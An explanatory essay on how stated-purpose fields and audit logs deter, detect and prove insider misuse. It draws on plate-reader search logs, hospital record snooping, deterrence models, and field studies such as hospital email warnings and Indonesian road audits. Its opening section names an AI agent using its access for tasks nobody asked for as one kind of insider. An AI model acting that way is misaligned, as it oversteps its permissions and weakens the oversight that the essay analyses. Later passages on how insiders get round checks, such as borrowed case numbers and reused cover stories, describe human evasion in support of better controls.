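# Stated-purpose fields and audit logs as controls on insider misuse of powerful tools

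## What a stated-purpose field and an audit log record

A stated-purpose field is a box or menu in a computer system where the user must say why they are taking an action, such as searching for a person or opening a file. An audit log records who did what in the system and when, sometimes with the user's stated reason. Police forces, hospitals, tax authorities and banks use these controls because they have to give large numbers of employees access to sensitive records and cannot predict which employee will need which record.

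Both controls are meant for insiders, the people or programs that have valid access to a system and can therefore misuse it without breaking in. Examples are a police officer who looks up a former partner's car and an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself through software tools) that uses its access for something nobody asked it to do. People disagree about whether the two controls prevent such misuse, reveal it or merely document it, partly because each control's name covers very different arrangements. For example, a stated-purpose field may accept any text or only an active case number, and a log may be read every week or never.

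### One search, from login to log entry

Plate readers are a convenient example because some American agencies publish their logs. These camera networks record passing license plates and let police search where a car has been. In the system sold by Flock, the most prominent American vendor, an officer signs in and types a plate. Since December 2025, the officer must also pick at least one offense type from a menu before the search will run. A second box, for a typed reason, is optional unless the officer's agency requires it or the officer picks "Other" from the menu (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). The system then returns the sightings of the car and adds a row to the log.

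Cal Poly Police Department's *ALPR Transparency* page contains the Californian campus force's search log. Each row gives the user's name, the agency, the number of camera networks searched, the reason, the time and the type of search. Most of the reasons entered on one afternoon in April 2026 contain only the menu item for vehicle theft and a dash, because the user left the text box empty. In two rows the user added a note about a lookout notice for a vehicle possibly involved in a suspicious incident, which a reader could use to look for the incident. The log uses Coordinated Universal Time, so a search stamped 9:34 PM took place in the middle of the afternoon in California.

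A single inquiry can also produce several rows. The May 2026 log of the Sunriver Police Department (2026) in Oregon lists five searches within twelve seconds, all under the menu item for drunk driving and none with a typed note. The first covers one network and one day, and the last covers 123 networks and thirty days. Presumably one officer was widening one search, but the public version omits the user and the plate, so an outsider cannot be sure.

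Virginia State Police's *Automated License Plate Reader Auditing Guidelines* (2025) call for logs to record the date and time, the plate or other search term, the username, and the associated case number or call for service. In Britain, where plate readers are called automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), the Home Office's *National ANPR standards for policing and law enforcement* (2024) ask for the user's identity, the justification, the date and time, and any authorization the search needed.

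The ICO's *What is logging?*, guidance from the British data-protection regulator, describes a log as a record of the "who, what and when" of an action. The definition does not include "why". The system observes which account ran the search, for which plate and at what time, but it cannot observe the purpose. The stated reason is what the user reported, and it appears in the same row as these much more reliable facts.

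### Why access control is not enough

Computer systems ordinarily rely on access control, which checks who the user is and whether that user has permission to open the record. This works well against outsiders but does little against insiders, because the same search of the same record can be proper or improper depending on its purpose. Suppose a nurse opens the chart of a patient on the ward at the start of a shift. The next day the nurse's neighbor is in the same bed, and the nurse opens the neighbor's chart out of curiosity. The account, permission and screen are identical on both days. The hospital could withdraw the permission, but then the nurse could not treat the neighbor.

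In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who used his patrol-car computer and valid credentials to run a license plate for a man who had offered him around $5,000. The search broke department policy, and prosecutors charged him under the federal computer-crime statute with exceeding his authorized access. The Court held that he had not done so, because the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not people who have improper motives for obtaining information they can already access. In the Court's words, "one either can or cannot access a computer system". The ruling interprets only one statute, and the sergeant's conduct could still break other rules. But the Court's description also fits how access control generally works. It checks whether a user may open a record without checking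 why, so a stated-purpose field is needed to record the reason the user gives, and a log to record what the user does.

### Forms of the stated-purpose field

Stated-purpose fields differ mainly in how far anyone can check what the user enters.

A menu allows the least checking. Software can easily count and filter its categories, but an entry such as "stolen vehicle" doesn't identify a particular vehicle or theft, so there is nothing to compare it with. The American Civil Liberties Union points out in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) that a menu gives users a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, whether or not the one they choose is accurate.

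Free text can be more or less useful to a reviewer than a menu choice. A street, a time or a colleague's name can be followed up, although a person has to read the entry and make inquiries, while one vague word gives the reviewer less than a menu choice would. Users also tend to enter details in free text that should not be there. New Zealand Police's *ANPR User Guidance* (2025) warns staff not to enter confidential details about live operations or suspects, since outside parties such as retailers may be able to see what they write.

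The third form is the case number, meaning any stated reason that points to a separate record and can be checked against it. The same guidance requires New Zealand officers to enter a file number or an event number in a set format, and does not accept an offence code, an operation name, a number plate or any other text. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* describes a looser rule, under which officers can enter a case number, a warrant number, a dispatch number or some other unique identifier. With any of these, a reviewer can open the record and see whether the plate is connected to it. However, an insider can enter the number of a real but unrelated case, and checking the number's format or confirming that the case exists will not catch this.

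The fourth form adds software that compares the case number with the agency's records system. Its effectiveness depends on whether the software confirms only that the case exists, or also that it is open and that this officer is working on it. The strictest version would require the plate to appear in the case file, which would block many legitimate searches, because detectives often search for a car before they have connected it to anything. A system can also require a case number without checking it automatically. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better...*, reported that Flock will make police enter a code from their records system before each search. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, the announcement by the company's chief executive, sets the end of the year as the deadline but does not mention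 any automatic comparison with that system, without which a person would still have to check the codes.

In all these plate-reader systems, the user normally fills in the field before seeing the result, and so cannot fit the reason to what the search turns up. An automatic match can run before the result appears, when it can block the search, or in a later batch, when it can only flag the search. Emergencies are the usual exception to filling in the field first. Flock's customers may skip the case code when a search is urgent, and the system then flags the search for an administrator, who reviews it after the result is known.

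Some organizations also require pre-approval, meaning a second person must consent before the action can run. British police may search recent plate data on their own authority, but under the Home Office standards an officer investigating an ordinary burglary needs an inspector's written authority to search data more than 90 days old. There must also be a reason for going back that far, such as a long delay in reporting the crime. New Zealand Police require a senior officer's approval before anyone tracks a vehicle live. The approval may be verbal if there is a serious threat to life, but someone must write it down before the end of the shift. Pre-approval slows every search it covers, which is presumably why police in both countries keep it for the more intrusive ones.

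### Forms of audit

A log only records actions until someone reads it. In an audit, a reviewer examines logged actions and judges whether they were proper. Audits differ in how the reviewer chooses which entries to examine.

The simplest kind of audit follows a complaint. When a person suspects that an officer has been looking them up, or a supervisor hears a rumor, the auditor pulls that officer's searches. The audit can be thorough because it is narrow, but it happens only if somebody is already suspicious.

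A random audit draws its sample by chance, so any user may be audited. The Home Office's *National Standards for Compliance and Audit of Law Enforcement ANPR* (2025) set the size of the sample but not how to draw it. Each quarter, every force must take a period of 30 consecutive days and review 5% of the searches in it that reached data more than 90 days old. For searches of newer data, the standards suggest that 2% will usually be enough. Thirty days is about a third of a quarter, so if searches are spread evenly and the draw is random, a given search has roughly one chance in 60 of being reviewed if it reached older data, and one in 150 if it did not. The reviewer must check at least that the search had any authorization it needed, that it reached no further back than necessary, and that the user fully recorded the reason. This minimum does not include checking whether the reason is true.

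A complete audit covers every record in a category, which is feasible when the category is small. The same audit standards require forces to review every access to data preserved for a particular criminal investigation, and require the national auditor to review every use of the system's most powerful administrator account.

Pattern detection also covers the whole log, but it uses software instead of a human reader. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), Flock's version looks for activity such as repeated searches for a single plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. The company keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers cannot work around them. A person still has to investigate what the software flags, because a detective on a long surveillance job and a stalker may produce the same search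 pattern. The software may also miss a single improper search if nothing about it is unusual.

Finally, outsiders can read logs that agencies publish. *Dropdown Reasons*, from the website Have I Been Flocked, sorts published searches by menu item and shows which agencies use which reasons. How much outsiders can learn depends on what the agency includes. Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*, announced that Flock's customers could publish the typed reason, the case number, both or neither. Thomas justified this partly on the grounds that officers sometimes type sensitive details of active investigations.

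Who reviews the records matters in every kind of audit. The British standards bar anyone with user access to the system from auditing it. The Robbinsdale, Minnesota, police department hired an outside firm, the Minnesota Security Consortium (2026), which has no access to the department's plate readers. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that in some American towns, the administrator who reviews the searches is the police chief, who may also use the system.

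### Four different jobs

People who say these controls "work" can mean that they do any of four jobs, and a control may do one well and another hardly at all. Suppose a tax-office clerk wants to read the tax return of a sister's ex-husband.

A control prevents the action if it keeps the clerk from ever seeing the return. Pre-approval can do this, as can an automatic check that blocks access when it finds no matching open case. A stated-purpose field can occasionally do it too. Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* describes a filter that returns no data when the reason given for a search contains a blocked keyword. This stops users who openly state a forbidden purpose, but they can get around it by typing something else.

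Deterrence is the reduction in misuse that comes from users expecting to be caught and punished. A deterred clerk could open the return but decides not to. That decision depends on what the clerk believes about the log, so a log that nobody reads can deter a clerk who thinks the office reads it closely. A thorough audit will not deter a clerk who has never heard of it.

Detection begins only after the misuse has happened. The detection probability is the chance that a given misuse is both noticed and recognized as misuse. An auditor may read the clerk's log entry, find the stated reason plausible, and move on to the next entry. To recognize the misuse, the auditor would need to know about the family connection, which the log does not record.

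Logs are best suited to proving misuse after someone already suspects it. In an example from the ICO's *What can we use logs for?*, an organization suspects that an employee has searched old files to check on a friend, and the log then shows who looked, when, and what they did. The suspicion in the Van Buren case also came from outside the log, when the man whom the sergeant had asked for money secretly recorded the conversation and took the recording to the sheriff's office. To prove misuse, each user needs an individual account, since a shared login doesn't show which person used it. The log entries must also still exist when the question comes up. The Virginia guidelines have agencies delete them after two years unless an investigation or court case needs them. A false stated reason doesn't help detect misuse if nobody checks it, but it can later be evidence that the access was deliberate.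 A tax clerk who entered a borrowed case number will find it hard to argue that opening the return was an accident.

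## How these controls could deter misuse

Since the 1960s, economists have modeled choices like a tax clerk's decision not to open a relative's return. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time. On this view, offenders may have the same basic motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

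Becker wrote the offender's expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). Here Y is the gain from the offense, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf. An insider can always leave the search alone and gain nothing, so misuse pays when

benefit > detection probability × penalty

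Suppose dismissal would cost the clerk $50,000 and the detection probability is 0.1%. The expected penalty is then $50, which may be enough to stop idle curiosity. It would not have stopped the sergeant in the Van Buren case, who was offered around $5,000. At the same detection probability, the penalty would have to exceed about $5 million to outweigh that offer.

### From the log entry to the penalty

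*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the criminological research, points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities, since the police must catch an offender before a court can convict and sentence one. For insiders, the corresponding steps are that the system logs the search, someone reviews the entry, the reviewer recognizes it as misuse, and the employer acts on it. The first three steps determine the probability of detection, but if the employer then does nothing, the penalty is zero or close to it.

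*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) describes hospital software that raises an alert when someone's access to a patient record looks suspicious. At the end of each audit cycle, auditors examine some of the alerts and decide which accesses were violations. An employee who snoops therefore goes undetected if the access raises no alert, if nobody picks the alert for review, or if the auditor finds the access plausible.

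An example with invented but reasonable numbers shows how likely an audit is to catch misuse. Suppose the system logs every search, auditors read a random 1% of them (close to the British minimum rates), and they recognize one in ten of the improper searches they read. The chance that the audit catches a single improper search is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If an officer looks up a former partner 180 times, about once a day for six months, the chance of catching the officer at least once is 1 − 0.999^180, or about 16%. There is an 84% chance that auditors would read at least one of the searches, but they would usually see nothing wrong with it.

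The calculation assumes that what happens to one search does not affect the chance of reviewing or recognizing another. That is doubtful if the officer uses the same cover story every time, because a reviewer who believes it once will probably believe it again. In the extreme case, any reviewer would see through one such officer's story in ten and no reviewer would question the rest, and the 16% falls to about 8%. Repetition can also work against the officer, because the sample has a 54% chance of containing two or more of the 180 searches, and a reviewer who remembers the plate may start asking questions.

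Insiders may also adapt to the audit. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that chooses which record accesses to inspect and how heavily to punish violations, knowing that an employee will learn the policy and then pick the most rewarding violation. The hospital does best when auditors inspect tempting records just often enough to make them equally attractive targets, and do not inspect records that few would want to misuse. A simple random audit, by contrast, is as likely to review a local celebrity's chart as any other.

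### Certainty and severity

In the inequality, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the detection probability. Detection needs staff, while threatening a penalty costs little unless it has to be carried out. Becker drew the awkward conclusion that, if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those very severely. An employer following this advice would rarely audit and would dismiss anyone it caught.

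Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the research arm of the U.S. Justice Department (NIJ), makes the same point. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law threatened some repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, and arrests in this group were about 20% lower than in a comparable one, a real effect but a small one for such a long sentence. By contrast, when police in one experiment roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13% without any change in sentences.

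Becker knew that the probability of punishment seemed to matter more than its severity, and inferred that offenders must like taking risks. Nagin's explanation fits insiders better. Much of what people suffer from an arrest is the reaction of family and friends and the loss of standing, which follow whatever the sentence. A nurse caught reading a neighbor's chart has to face colleagues, and perhaps the neighbor, even if the formal penalty is a warning. But there must still be some unpleasant consequence. Nagin cites an experiment in which people paid overdue fines once they faced a short, imminent jail term, and notes that certainty alone would not have made them pay.

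How far these findings apply to insiders is uncertain, because most concern street crime and visible police. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and misuse of a database resembles fraud more than robbery. Nagin also argues that police deter mainly as sentinels, whose presence stops people from offending, and much less by tracking offenders down later. An audit is closer to tracking offenders down, while a warning or a stated-purpose field on the screen is closer to a sentinel, provided that users believe someone is watching.

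### Why an unchecked reason is cheap talk

A stated-purpose field gives the reviewer a claim to judge, which might help with recognition, but an unchecked claim is very close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that takes no effort or sacrifice to send and that the recipient cannot verify. An officer looking for a former partner can type "stolen vehicle", just as an officer looking for a stolen car would, and has good reason to hide the real purpose.

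A reviewer learns little from a stated reason that appears about as often in improper searches as in proper ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misuse after reading the reason are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, where the ratio is the share of improper searches that give this reason divided by the share of proper searches that give it. Suppose 0.5% of all searches are improper. If 30% of both proper and improper searches say "stolen vehicle", the ratio is 1 and the probability of misuse stays at 0.5%. If the phrase appears in 36% of improper searches and still 30% of proper ones, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises to 0.6%.

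A case number changes this if the reviewer opens the file. Suppose the file shows no link to the plate in 10% of proper searches, because the officer mistyped the number or has not yet connected the car to the case. Suppose it also shows no link in 80% of improper searches, because the insider finds a case that fits only 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a missing link is then 8, which raises the probability of misuse from 0.5% (one search in 200) to about 3.9% (one in 26). Most searches without a link are still proper, but the reviewer can now ask the officer specifically about the missing link. When the link is there, the probability of misuse falls to about 0.1%.

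Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, found the same dependence on checking in a model of applicants who can fake what they tell a decision maker such as a lender. In their numerical example, an applicant can win acceptance by inventing an asset figure, at a loss of 0.2, or by earning a genuine credential, at a loss of 0.6. Getting caught faking adds a loss of 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss from faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A lender that never checked would do best to give the asset figure little or no weight, and a case number that nobody looks up likewise deserves little or no weight.

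Checkable reasons can have a large effect on the officer with 180 searches. The table is based on the same 1% random audit and the assumption that checkable reasons raise the share of audited improper searches recognized as improper from one in ten to one in two.

| Chance of catching the officer | Reviewers recognize 1 in 10 | Reviewers recognize 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One improper search | 0.1% | 0.5% |
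| 180 searches, independent | 16% | 59% |
| 180 searches, one cover story that always works or always fails | 8% | 42% |

Someone who misuses the system only once still has very little to fear. To change that, auditors would have to review far more of the log, which is affordable only with software.

### False alarms

Pattern detection avoids the limit of sampling, but it also flags people who have done nothing wrong. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection software. Intruders are so rare that even a small error rate among legitimate users produces more false alarms than real ones, and the same is true of insiders who misuse their access.

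If 500 of a system's 100,000 users (0.5%) are misusing it, a detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 450 of them and miss 50. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500 users, that adds 995 false alarms, and only 31% of the 1,445 people flagged would be misusing the system. Catching all 500 would raise that share only to 33%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 47%.

Flagging single searches instead of users makes the problem much worse. If each user runs 1,000 searches a year and each of the 500 misusers runs five improper ones, only 2,500 searches in 100 million are improper. With the same error rates, the detector would raise about a million false alarms, and roughly one flag in 445 would be correct. This is one reason to look for patterns across many searches, even though a single improper search will then usually go undetected.

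An organization cannot simply act on every flag, but ignoring the flags makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for attacks from outside. Somebody has to investigate the 1,445 cases, and the outcome again depends on whether that person can tell proper use from improper use. Stated reasons that can be checked help here too. But a reviewer who finds that two out of three flags are mistaken may start to dismiss them quickly, and would then recognize less of the misuse.

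False accusations also affect how much auditing is worth doing. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, welfare is highest when the audit is just strong enough to deter faking. Beyond that point, more auditing mainly harms honest people. They also found that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare detection with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties. An employer choosing between more reviewers and harsher threats may well be in the firm's position, since the wrongly accused employee bears most of the harm.

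### Effects that need no punishment

Some people misuse a system without weighing the risks. *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015) uses scenarios about university staff, including one in which an employee looks up a student's grades because her father, a friend of the employee, is worried about her. Such an employee may never think about the chance of being caught, but a screen that asks for a reason might still change what they do next.

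The main theory is accountability theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people behave when they expect to justify themselves to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed how accountability affects a wide range of judgments and choices, and separated several of its ingredients: the presence of another person, identifiability, the expectation of being evaluated, and having to give reasons. Vance and colleagues, who later tested some of these ingredients on employees, contrast the theory with deterrence, which works through sanctions. Accountability works through people's wish to think well of themselves and to have others approve of them, so it can influence behavior even where no sanction exists.

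Identifiability is the easiest ingredient to build into software. A log always links a search to an account, but users may forget this while they work. Showing their name and photograph on the search screen reminds them. Vance and colleagues cite a classic study of Halloween trick-or-treating, in which children on their own were much less likely to take extra candy than children in a group.

A stated-purpose field could also prompt reflection, since people who expect to explain a decision may think it through more carefully. But Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that helps makes people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. Users fill in a stated-purpose field before they search, but they know which answers the organization accepts, especially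 when a menu lists them. People who know what an audience wants to hear tend to supply it without much thought. On this account, an open question that a respected colleague will read should prompt more reflection than a menu.

Friction is a simpler mechanism. A few seconds of typing may be enough to put off someone idly curious, though probably not someone determined to find a former partner. The field also slows down everyone else. If 100,000 users each run ten searches a day, a field that takes five seconds to fill in takes up almost 1,400 hours of work a day. Users have an incentive to save time by typing the same word for every search, and if they do, the field no longer slows them down much or makes them reflect.

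The field also makes it harder for employees to claim later that they didn't know they needed a work purpose. An employee running a search to help a worried father might realize while filling in the field that the search is against the rules, which a yearly training course may not have made clear. This works best if the field states the rule, for example that employees may not look up friends or relatives, even with good intentions.

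Asking for a reason could also put people off searches they ought to make. Hospitals worry about this with "break the glass" systems, which let staff override an access restriction in an emergency. In *Justifying Breaking the Glass*, Eargle, Vance and colleagues proposed laboratory experiments to test whether having to give a reason instead makes staff more willing to use the override when they have a good one, while also deterring improper overrides.

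## Experiments on monitored employees and officials

The closest thing to an experiment on an audit log took place at a large academic medical center. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that the center's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff between January and July 2018. Each had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The center emailed 219 of them the same night, saying that it had noticed the access, knew of no work reason for it, and regarded opening records without authority as a breach of privacy. It did not email the other 225. By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2%) had done it again, compared with 90 of the unwarned ones (40%).

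The system recorded and flagged these accesses in both groups. The 40% therefore indicates how much misuse continues when software searches an access log but users hear nothing about what it finds. Those 90 employees opened records improperly another 326 times, an average of 3.6 times each. The 40% may be too low, because the trial ended on a fixed date and someone first flagged in late July had only a few days to repeat the offense. But Jiang and colleagues don't report what the center had told its staff about the monitoring, which could not have deterred employees who didn't know about it.

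Nearly all the repeats (313 of 326) involved the patient whose record the employee had opened the first time, as did all four repeats among warned employees. Presumably many of these employees were following the illness of somebody they knew. The center forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends or coworkers without prior written authorization, but an employee who checks a parent's test results may not think of it as snooping. Such an employee would have learned from the email both that the center could see the access and that it was against the rules. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two. If learning the rule accounted for most of the effect, a clear statement of it on the screen might achieve much of the same result without any audit.

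The pattern also limits the trial's evidence about new victims. In the unwarned group, 13 of the improper accesses after the first involved a different patient, compared with none in the warned group. This difference is in the same direction as the main result, but it is based on very few cases.

### How far to trust the hospital result

Jiang and colleagues call their trial "nonrandomized" and followed a reporting guideline for nonrandomized studies, yet they write that the 219 employees were "randomly selected". The trial's registration record, as reproduced by Veeva, a company that lists clinical trials, describes "a randomized trial". If a privacy officer chose by hand whom to warn, the officer might have picked people who seemed likely to stop anyway. The article does not compare the two groups by job or department, so readers cannot check for this. Still, selection alone is unlikely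 to explain so large a gap, because 94 employees repeated the offense and the officer would have had to leave 90 of them unwarned.

The article's methods section also includes a sentence about comparing the Medicaid costs of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, evidently left over from a different paper. Culbertson, whom SC Magazine identifies as the chief executive of Protenus, worked for that company, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records and stands to gain from evidence that monitoring and warnings work. The two university researchers who analyzed the data received it with the identities of staff and patients removed, so they could not trace a case back to a person.

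The outcome data also came from the monitoring system. It flagged staff outside the patient's treatment team, so a warned employee who asked a colleague on the ward to look instead would have counted as a success. The true effect of the email may be somewhat smaller than the 95% reduction that Jiang and colleagues report, although such evasion would have to be common to explain the whole difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

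Everyone in the trial had already misused the system at least once. The hospital must have had other employees who were curious about a neighbor's record but did not open it, perhaps because they knew about the log, and the trial did not count them. It therefore does not show how many first offenses the log prevented, or whether an email to all staff would have prevented more. The trial also covered only one hospital over seven months.

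The email suggests a way to reduce the burden of false alarms from pattern detection. The center sent it the same night, before anyone had verified that the access was improper. All the accesses in the study later proved to be real violations, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the system produced. But emailing an innocent nurse about one record does far less harm than a disciplinary investigation and takes almost no staff time. An organization could send many such emails even if most of the flags were mistaken, as long as the wording left room for a good explanation.

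To keep the comparison valid, the center disciplined nobody until the trial ended, which left patients exposed to continued misuse by the unwarned employees. It then disciplined the offenders in both groups.

### Announced audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the prospect of an audit deters wrongdoing. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Local teams bought the materials and hired the workers, and could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for labor that neighbors had donated. The government normally audited about 4% of projects. Olken chose some areas at random, and officials in those villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

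Measuring the theft took more work than the audits did. After each road was finished, engineers dug ten sample holes in it to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost when none is stolen.

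In villages with the ordinary audit risk, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the effect range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical model, and Olken summarizes it as a reduction of about eight points, or 30% of what had been going missing. The reduction was about the same in villages that auditors did not visit until after the engineers had taken their measurements. Auditors had not yet had a chance to correct anything in those villages, so the expectation of an audit must have caused the reduction.

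As in the hospital, the comparison group left records. Every village had to account for all the money it received at a public meeting before receiving the next installment. More than a quarter of the money still went missing. The villages exaggerated quantities of materials such as gravel, which are hard to verify once the road is built, but hardly falsified prices, which anyone can look up. Similarly, an officer filling in a stated-purpose field can report the license plate and time accurately while lying about the purpose.

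### Why a certain audit left a fifth of the money missing

Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the spending was unaccounted for. Olken first checked whether the auditors were incompetent or bribed, and concluded that neither was entirely true. Their paperwork checks did pick up signs of theft, since villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less missing money.

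The auditors rarely found proof of misuse. They found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of their findings were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily expense ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious, but somebody may have lost it. Auditors of a search log face similar uncertainty when a case number has no visible link to the license plate searched, and they have less evidence than the village auditors, who could at least inspect the road.

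The effect of audits also depended on the penalty. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main threats were public embarrassment and losing office. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates imply that audits reduced the missing share to about 6%, as the simple deterrence model predicts. A police force would gain little from doubling its audits if officers expected at worst a reminder of the policy.

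In the audited villages, more project jobs went to relatives of the people in charge. The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but did not check for family ties. Olken reads the increase in family hiring as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, but notes that relatives may also have been better or more reliable workers.

Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to do the checking. In some villages, the researchers distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some they added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40% and villagers sent in hundreds of comments, but the average amount of missing money hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which individual workers had a reason to care about, but had no effect on missing materials, where the loss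 to any one villager was small. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, bypassing a village government that might give them to its supporters. These results suggest caution about relying on the public to read published search logs. A resident who suspects an officer of tracking their car has a strong reason to read a log, but few people will read thousands of rows on behalf of strangers, and agencies often remove the plate numbers that a victim would need to find.

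### Partial audits and automatic monitoring at work

Few employers can audit everything, so the effect of changing a partial audit rate matters more in practice than the effect of going from 4% to 100%. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied this among call-center employees who solicited donations by telephone. Their pay depended partly on the number of pledges they reported, which gave them a reason to report false ones. The employer checked by calling some of the supposed donors back, and the experiment varied the rate of monitoring.

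A significant share of the employees behaved as Becker's model predicts and made more false claims when monitoring was lighter. But a substantial share did not respond to the changes, and whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general. An organization's audits therefore probably influence only some of the insiders who use its tools. Others would not misuse the records even if nobody checked, and a survey of how staff feel about their employer might help estimate how many.

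*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a working paper published in a journal two years later, examined theft in 392 restaurants belonging to five companies. The restaurants had installed software that searches sales data for signs of employee theft. Because they installed it on different dates, the researchers could compare changes in restaurants that had just installed it with changes over the same period in those that had not yet installed it. This design is weaker than a randomized experiment because it assumes that the companies did not choose the dates in response to changes in theft, which Pierce and colleagues consider plausible.

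Theft fell and productivity rose after restaurants installed the monitoring software. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, revenue increased by about 7%. Revenue also rises when waiters sell more, so this figure does not measure theft. Pierce and colleagues attribute both changes mainly to existing employees behaving differently, and much less to restaurants replacing thieves with honest staff. This supports deterrence as the explanation, because most of the improvement would have come from turnover if the software had mainly helped managers identify and dismiss thieves.

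The restaurants presumably recorded their sales before they bought the software, which added an automatic search of those records. However, theft by waiters is much easier to recognize than a dishonest database search, because it leaves a pattern of canceled bills and missing money. A police officer who looks up a former partner leaves the database unchanged.

Monitoring can also have no effect on misconduct it doesn't cover. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins, and in some groups checked their work and penalized mistakes. The checks improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh. They did not affect theft, which the researchers did not visibly monitor, and about 10% of the students stole. The monitored students were also substantially less punctual. This may be because people who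 feel distrusted give less in return, which would harm a hospital that depends on the goodwill of its nurses.

An audit log has similar gaps. It records the search but not what the user does with the result, such as reading an address to a friend over the telephone. If auditors look only at searches, an insider with a legitimate reason to open a record can still pass on its contents.

### Cues on the screen

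The experiments described so far changed how much checking took place or told people about it. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, asked whether the design of the system could have a similar effect by making users feel accountable. They used a factorial survey, in which respondents read short scenarios with randomly varied details and rate how likely they would be to do what the character does. In their 2015 study, Vance and colleagues applied the method to images of a records system, varying what appeared on the screen.

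The design had four kinds of cue. One made users more identifiable, one reminded them that the system was logging their actions, one reminded them that somebody would audit those actions, and one gave them a sense that other people were present. Separating the logging cue from the audit cue is useful here because it distinguishes being recorded from being reviewed. The cues made respondents feel more accountable, and those who felt more accountable reported weaker intentions to break the access rules.

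Vance's *Deterring Unauthorized Access by Insiders* measures people's intention to violate the policy rather than their conduct. Respondents who read about an employee looking up a student's grades have no worried friend on the telephone and gain nothing from saying they would do the same. They also know which answer sounds better, particularly when the screen in the scenario has just mentioned an audit. And they see the cue a few times in one sitting, whereas employees would see it many times a day and might soon stop noticing it. The surveys are reasonable evidence that users understand the cues and take them to mean that someone is watching, but they do not show whether the cues would have stopped any of the 90 hospital employees.

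The four cues did not include having to give a reason, the remaining component of accountability. There is therefore less direct evidence for the stated-purpose field than for showing a photograph of the user in the corner of the screen.

### Promises of honesty

The nearest substitute is research on honesty declarations. Some stated-purpose fields amount to a declaration, such as a box the user ticks to confirm that a search is for official business. Nobody can verify the claim, so any effect has to come from the user's reluctance to lie.

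A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues seemed to show that people lie less on tax and insurance forms when they sign a statement of truthfulness at the top rather than the bottom. The proposed explanation was that an early signature makes people think about ethics while they can still act on it. This would be encouraging for stated-purpose fields, since users fill them in before searching. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

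In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included all five original authors, reported six failed attempts to reproduce the result. Five tested new variations of the idea, with 4,559 participants in total, and the sixth repeated one of the original laboratory experiments. Data Colada, a blog that examines the data behind published behavioral research, then presented evidence of fraud in the original paper's third study, a field experiment with a sample of 13,488. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021. A later Data Colada post, *Clusterfake*, described problems in the data of the first laboratory study as well.

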